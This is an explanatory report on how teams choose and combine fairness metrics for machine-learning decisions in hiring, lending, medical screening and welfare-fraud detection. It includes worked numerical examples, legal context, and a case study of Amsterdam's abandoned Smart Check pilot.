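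A separate federal rule may also end. Since 1966, it has required employers with at least 100 workers to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff in ten job categories each year. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose abolishing the rule, arguing that the data are unnecessary for enforcement and may promote discrimination. The EEOC (2026) took comments until August 24. The reports can't show selection rates because they count current workers rather than applicants. Employers could still keep their own records without the rule. However, Jackson Lewis notes that reporting rules in California and Massachusetts largely build on the same federal categories.

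US federal credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages, so lenders often estimate race. New York City doesn't accept such estimates in its audits of hiring tools.

EU data protection law gives special protection to data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not to data on sex or age. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that alternatives, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The Commission's 2025 proposal would extend this permission to other AI systems. The permission is for detecting and correcting bias, so it does not give lenders a general right to use race in each loan decision.

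### Should a parity test begin with base rates?

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights requires a test equivalent to demographic parity when an organisation uses profiling to choose people for closer investigation. Bargh and colleagues object that the Institute's framework for assessing indirect discrimination doesn't mention false positive or false negative rates. They argue that anyone using such a test should first check whether base rates differ between groups. The check should cover the people the organisation profiles, since their base rates may differ from those in the data used to develop the model.

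But unequal base rates may themselves result from discrimination. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that if police arrest one group more readily, a base-rate check could lead investigators to excuse the disparity they are trying to find. Bargh and colleagues partly agree and advise caution with labels that come from past human decisions, such as hiring.

Under Title VII's three steps, a selection gap starts the inquiry, and the employer must then defend its method, including the performance data behind it. This order suggests that base rates are better used as evidence in the employer's justification, where the other side can challenge the labels, than as a condition for investigating. If base rates were checked first, the employer could dismiss a gap by citing labels that nobody had questioned. In the earlier promotion example, the supervisors' false ratings would have explained away the entire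 gap.

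## How should a team choose or combine metrics for a deployment?

Anti-discrimination law rarely specifies a metric, so most teams have to choose one themselves. A team chooses better if it works out how its decisions affect people, and whether its labels are reliable, before it looks at software. The first four questions below help the team choose a metric. The last two determine which methods can enforce that metric, and may lead the team to switch to a simpler one.

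### Six questions, in order

1. What does the decision do to people, and which error harms them most? If a positive prediction brings a benefit, such as a loan, the worst error is usually refusing someone who qualifies, which points to equal opportunity for people with Y = 1. If it brings a burden, such as a fraud investigation, the worst error is burdening someone who did nothing wrong, which points to equal false positive rates. Equalized odds fits when both errors do serious harm. Demographic parity fits when being left out is itself the harm, whatever the label says.
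2. Can the team trust the label, and does everyone have one? Bargh and colleagues observe that organisations use parity where they lack a ground truth and can use equalized odds where they have one. A team with doubtful labels should first look for better ones. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, recounts how a US healthcare algorithm used past costs as a stand-in for medical need and so favoured white patients over Black patients. Equal error rates measured against costs could not have exposed this. If only people accepted in the past have labels, the measured error rates describe only those people until a random trial supplies the rest.
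3. Do base rates differ, and why? If they match, the team can require both metrics. If they differ because someone recorded outcomes unequally, error rates inherit the mistake and parity is safer. If the difference is real, the team must decide whether its decisions should pass it on. A hospital should test more people where a disease is more common, while a college may decide that unequal schooling shouldn't determine who gets in.
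4. What does the law require? A US employer has reason to watch selection rates even if it aims for equal error rates, and may not set a different test cut-off for each group.
5. Is every group large enough? Parity needs enough people in each group, and equalized odds needs enough for each combination of group and label. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, shows how badly tiny groups can distort a result. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One model's equalized odds gap was 1.00 with them and 0.30 without them.
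6. May the team use the protected attribute, and when? If it may use A for each decision, group thresholds are the simplest method. If it may use A only during development, it needs constrained training, an adversary or weights. A team that buys predictions from a vendor can't retrain the model, so it has to adjust the outputs. A team with no data on A can't measure either metric without estimating A.

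Some common combinations of answers lead to these choices.

| Answers | Metric | Workable method |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, trusted labels for everyone, A available for each decision | equal opportunity | one threshold per group |
| Both errors harmful, trusted labels, A available only in training | equalized odds | constrained training, or an adversary that receives Y |
| Burden, trusted labels | equal false positive rates | thresholds or constraints that compare only people with Y = 0 |
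| Benefit, labels missing or doubtful | demographic parity, overall or within strata | parity constraint, or an adversary that doesn't receive Y |
| Too few people with each label | demographic parity, with margins of error | parity constraint, while the team collects more labels |

A team should measure its existing gap before correcting anything. Narla applied Fairlearn's threshold method for demographic parity to 21 combinations of model and dataset. It narrowed the parity gap in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 20 points and widened it in 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points. The five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla either ignored groups with fewer than 30 test records or chose the thresholds on data the model had not trained on. The evidence on small gaps comes from only four cases, and the largest increase among them was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Still, a team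 with a gap of 1 point has little to gain from a correction and can easily check whether one widens the gap.

### Three cases with different answers

Suppose a job site uses a model to decide who sees an ad for an engineering job. The label records whether a person clicks, which is weak evidence of whether that person could do the job. Among people who meet the stated requirements, 30 percent of the men and 10 percent of the women would click. A model with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups satisfies equalized odds, yet it shows the ad to 31 percent of the men and 17 percent of the women. Many qualified women never learn about the job, and because they are missing from the next round of click data, the difference can widen.

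Demographic parity among people who meet the requirements suits this case better. The site can impose it through constrained training, so the finished model doesn't need anyone's sex as an input. The same reasoning applies to shortlisting when the only labels are past hiring decisions. An employer with good performance data for a broad range of workers could instead aim for equal opportunity and monitor selection rates. In the US, either employer would need legal advice on training a model to change selection rates.

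Repayment prediction leads to a different choice because repayment is a real outcome that matters to both lender and applicant. A refused applicant who would have repaid loses a loan, and an approved applicant who defaults may end up worse off. Equal opportunity is a reasonable main target, with false positive rates reported alongside it. A US lender that can't ask about race can't set thresholds by race, but it may be able to train and test its model with estimates of race, subject to legal advice. It also needs a small random trial of loans to people it would normally refuse.

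Narla's test on Lending Club loans shows why the lender shouldn't rely on a parity ratio. The model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely to default 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the correction for parity, the ratio was 0.97, but the share of borrowers flagged had risen from under 4 percent to about 40 percent in every income quarter, twice the actual default rate. Low-income borrowers were therefore far more likely to be refused than before the correction. Part of the rise occurred because the new thresholds maximized the average of the accuracy on defaulters and the accuracy on repayers, instead of overall accuracy.

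*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical screening example in which a model picks people for a diabetes blood test. Early detection can prevent serious illness, a needless test takes a little time, and a health service could in principle test everyone. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in one group and 100 of 1,000 in another have undiagnosed diabetes, and the model has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3 in both groups. It selects 420 people from the first group and 360 from the second.

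The service could reach demographic parity by dropping 60 people at random from those selected for testing in the first group, but about 26 of them would have diabetes. It could instead add 60 random tests in the second group, which would find about one more case. Neither change makes medical sense, so equal opportunity is the better guide. The service should also set a minimum, such as finding 90 percent of cases in every group, because finding only half the cases in each would also satisfy equal opportunity. If the model misses more cases in one group, the service can lower that group's threshold without testing fewer people in other groups.

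When a positive prediction is a fraud flag rather than a benefit, the error that harms people is a false positive instead of a false negative. A higher true positive rate means that investigators catch more of a group's real fraud, which doesn't benefit its members. A model can have equal true positive rates and still wrongly flag 10 percent of honest applicants in one group and 5 percent in another, exposing them to needless investigations. Ratios between groups also depend on which outcome is compared. If the flag rates are 4 and 2 percent, the first group is flagged twice as often, but the ratio of the unflagged shares is 0.96 to 0.98, or about 0.98, which looks close to parity.

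### What guides recommend and what teams do

Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) introduced an open-source audit toolkit in *Aequitas* and noted that researchers had not agreed on which metric to use. The Aequitas project's Fairness Tree turns the choice into a series of questions, including whether an intervention is *punitive* or *assistive*, that is, whether it imposes a burden or provides a benefit. According to *What is the Fairness Tree?*, the tool suits organisations that allocate resources, and its intended users include policy staff, members of affected communities and developers.

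Users answer from their own perspectives, so their answers can conflict. A patient without diabetes may hardly mind a needless blood test, while a programme manager sees it as wasted money. A team can use such disagreements to find out whose losses its metric leaves out. The tree helps most with the first of the six questions, and a team still has to check its labels, group sizes and legal limits separately. *The Fairness Field Guide* argues more broadly that philosophy, sociology and law should inform the choice, because a purely technical choice ignores the effects on society after deployment.

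Many teams don't explicitly choose a fairness metric. In the interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), some practitioners described using Fairlearn to compare parity, equalized odds and calibration. At least seven inferred fairness from general measures such as accuracy, AUC or the F1 score. These measures reveal differences between groups only if someone calculates them separately for each group.

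A personnel manager who uses software that builds models automatically might never learn that there is a choice of fairness metric. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, used hiring data to examine eight such tools. Very few had a dashboard for group metrics such as the demographic parity gap, and few could monitor bias after deployment.

People outside the field often prefer a metric other than demographic parity or equalized odds. *I think this is fair* (2025) let participants choose from eight metrics or define their own. They chose *counterfactual fairness*, under which a person's result would be the same had that person belonged to another group, 31 times. They defined their own metric 28 times and chose equal opportunity 20 times, parity within strata 18 times and equalized odds 10 times. According to the study, AI experts often prefer demographic parity because it is easier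 to implement and common in legal settings. Testing counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how group membership affects every feature, which few teams could defend. The participants' choices are therefore better evidence of what people want explained to them than of what a team can enforce.

### Should a metric set the policy at all?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues would choose a policy by its consequences. A college, for example, would state what it values, such as well-prepared students and a diverse class, and then look for the admissions policy that best achieves both. They prove that, for such goals, common fairness criteria almost always lead to a *strongly Pareto dominated* policy, meaning that everyone who values some mix of these goals would prefer another available policy. In their admissions example, enforcing several popular criteria produces a class that is both less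 diverse and less prepared than it could have been.

Diabetes screening shows how requiring equal false positive rates can hurt the people it should protect. Suppose a test is worth having for anyone whose risk exceeds 1.5 percent. As with detention, using a single threshold gives the group with more diabetes a higher false positive rate. A clinic could equalize the rates by raising that group's threshold to 2.5 percent, but its members with risks between 1.5 and 2.5 percent would then miss a test worth having. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say the spirit of their critique also applies to constraints that allow small differences between groups.

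In an earlier paper with the same title, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and treating people with similar risks alike. This can require using the protected attribute. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Wisconsin has therefore used separate tools for men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept exceptions to a single threshold, such as allowing a lender to set different standards for different groups to improve the long-run distribution of wealth.

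The argument is strongest for diabetes screening, where patients and doctors want roughly the same thing. It is harder to apply to hiring, where people disagree about the goals. It also depends on the label as much as equalized odds does. The result doesn't count against every use of demographic parity. For example, a college that admits the best-prepared applicants from each group at equal rates may well be making the best available tradeoff between preparation and diversity.

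Teams can use fairness metrics and still apply a test suggested by the critics. Before adopting a constraint, they can list the people who would receive a different decision under it and ask who gains and who loses. Baumann derived the best decision rules under various fairness constraints and found cases in which a constraint made some subgroups significantly worse off, a harm that a table of group averages can easily hide.

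### Ways to combine metrics

The simplest combination constrains one metric and monitors the other. The bank could minimize errors while requiring

|TPR₀ − TPR₁| ≤ 0.05,

and report the ratio of selection rates every month. This works even when the team can't legally or practically enforce the second metric. But nothing in training stops the monitored gap from growing, as it did when parity penalties more than doubled the gap in true positive rates on the Adult data. The team therefore needs to decide in advance how large a gap would make it stop or retrain the model.

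A second approach limits both gaps during training:

minimize errors, subject to parity gap ≤ ε₁ and equalized odds gap ≤ ε₂.

The method of Agarwal and colleagues can do this because each constraint has its own tolerance. They warn that their guarantees become "vacuous" if the constraints contradict each other. Exact demographic parity and exact equalized odds don't strictly contradict each other, because uninformative models satisfy both. When base rates differ, the software could therefore run without an error and return a model that selects people essentially at random.

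Tolerances avoid this if they are wide enough. The bank's base rates differ by 0.20, so limits of 5 points on each gap cap TPR − FPR at 0.10/0.20, or 0.50, a little below the 0.55 to 0.60 its original model achieved. Limits of 1 point each would cap it at 0.10. A team can pick tolerances to suit the model it already has, so it should set them before it sees the results.

If nobody can say in advance what tolerances are reasonable, the team can map the trade-off. With five limits for each metric, it would train 25 models, plot their accuracy against both gaps and discard any model that is worse than another on all three measures. The people responsible for the policy can then see, for example, that closing the last 2 points of the parity gap lowers accuracy more than closing the first 10. They may still have many models to choose from. Because the model that looks best among 25 does so partly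 by luck, the team should choose on one set of data and report results on another that it hasn't used.

The fourth approach requires parity only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, S:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, S = s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, S = s), for every stratum s.

*Conditional statistical parity* requires equal selection rates among people who share a relevant feature, such as a useful certificate. If 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants to a hospital post have the certificate, and the hospital selects half of those with it and a tenth of those without, it meets this requirement while selecting 34 men and 26 women. Agarwal and colleagues' method can enforce the constraint because it can condition on any feature that doesn't depend on the model's predictions. D3M Research Group's *Fair Optimal Classification Trees* describes a tool that builds fairness requirements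 of this kind into decision trees.

The result depends on which strata the team treats as legitimate. If employers gave men better access to the certificate, a model can meet the condition and still pass that advantage on. Finer strata also weaken the condition. If S includes every feature the model uses, any model that doesn't use A as an input will pass, however strong its proxies for A are. Small strata also bring back the sample-size problem. A team should be able to justify each stratum without reference to the model, and should report the overall selection rates too.

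### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested several of these choices in public when it tried to build a fair welfare-fraud model. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit some homes unannounced, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that excluded nationality, sex and age.

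Being flagged was a burden, so the city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It chose to equalize the *false positive share*, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model.

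| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The false positive share makes the disparity look much smaller than the false positive rate does, because

false positive share = (1 − p) × FPR.

The figures imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants had a positive label, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged. If the city had reduced the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7 percent, honest non-Dutch applicants would still have been about a third more likely to face investigation than honest Dutch applicants, with a false positive rate of 34 percent compared with 26 percent. The labels came from caseworkers' judgments,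 which the city admitted were open to interpretation, so part of the difference in base rates may not have been real.

The original model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom investigators had judged worth investigating and more weight to those they had cleared, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This is the pattern of reweighing for demographic parity, which does not directly target the false positive share. On the test data, the two groups still ended with nearly the same false positive share. But the gap in the reliability of flags grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, also grew.

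Before the pilot, *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original pattern. It also flagged more applications than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the ones that needed investigation.

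Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population. The reversal is harder to explain, and part of it could be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, a 22 percent difference would be 2.2 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. If it wrongly flagged 30 percent of the men, the difference would be 6.6 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Neither account of the pilot gives the margins of error.

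In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Some of the team had wanted another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The council that represents welfare recipients had objected to the project itself. It told the city in 2022 that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so the model was disproportionate whatever its error rates. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why the city didn't look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Baumann describes a similar project in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where researchers helped build a system that offers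 rental assistance to people before they ask. The main error in such a system is overlooking someone who needs help, so equal opportunity would be the natural metric.

### What to record and re-measure after launch

A later team can't tell whether a model still meets its target unless someone wrote the target down exactly. Defrance and colleagues propose an information sheet for each mitigation method, listing its software version, its mathematical definition of fairness, the kinds of protected attribute it handles, any guarantee it offers and the datasets on which people have tested it. A deployment needs a few more entries:

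- the answers to the six questions, and who gave them
- the definition and source of the label, and which people lack one
- the formula for each gap, the groups compared and the smallest group counted
- the thresholds, the tolerances and the date of the data behind them
- the counts for each group, so that others can calculate metrics the team didn't choose

A team can check selection rates every week, and should check error rates and base rates as labels arrive. It should repeat all these measurements after each retraining, change of vendor or move into a new region. It should also take them for combined groups, such as migrant women, whenever there is enough data.

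Narla tested a monitor that subtracts 0.11 from the parity gap in each period, adds any excess to a running total, and raises an alert when the total passes 0.10. A steady gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 each time and triggers an alert in the third period, while a gap of 0.12 takes 11 periods. Of 21 corrected models, the monitor flagged nine almost immediately because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.10. It flagged five more within eight periods of a simulated deterioration. Narla had no data from a real deployment, so the monitor's false alarm rate is unknown. With 100 people per group and a true selection rate of 30 percent in both, chance alone would push the measured gap above 0.11 in about one period in 11.

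An alert is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. The team should name who can suspend the model and what process would replace it, and measure that process in the same way. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
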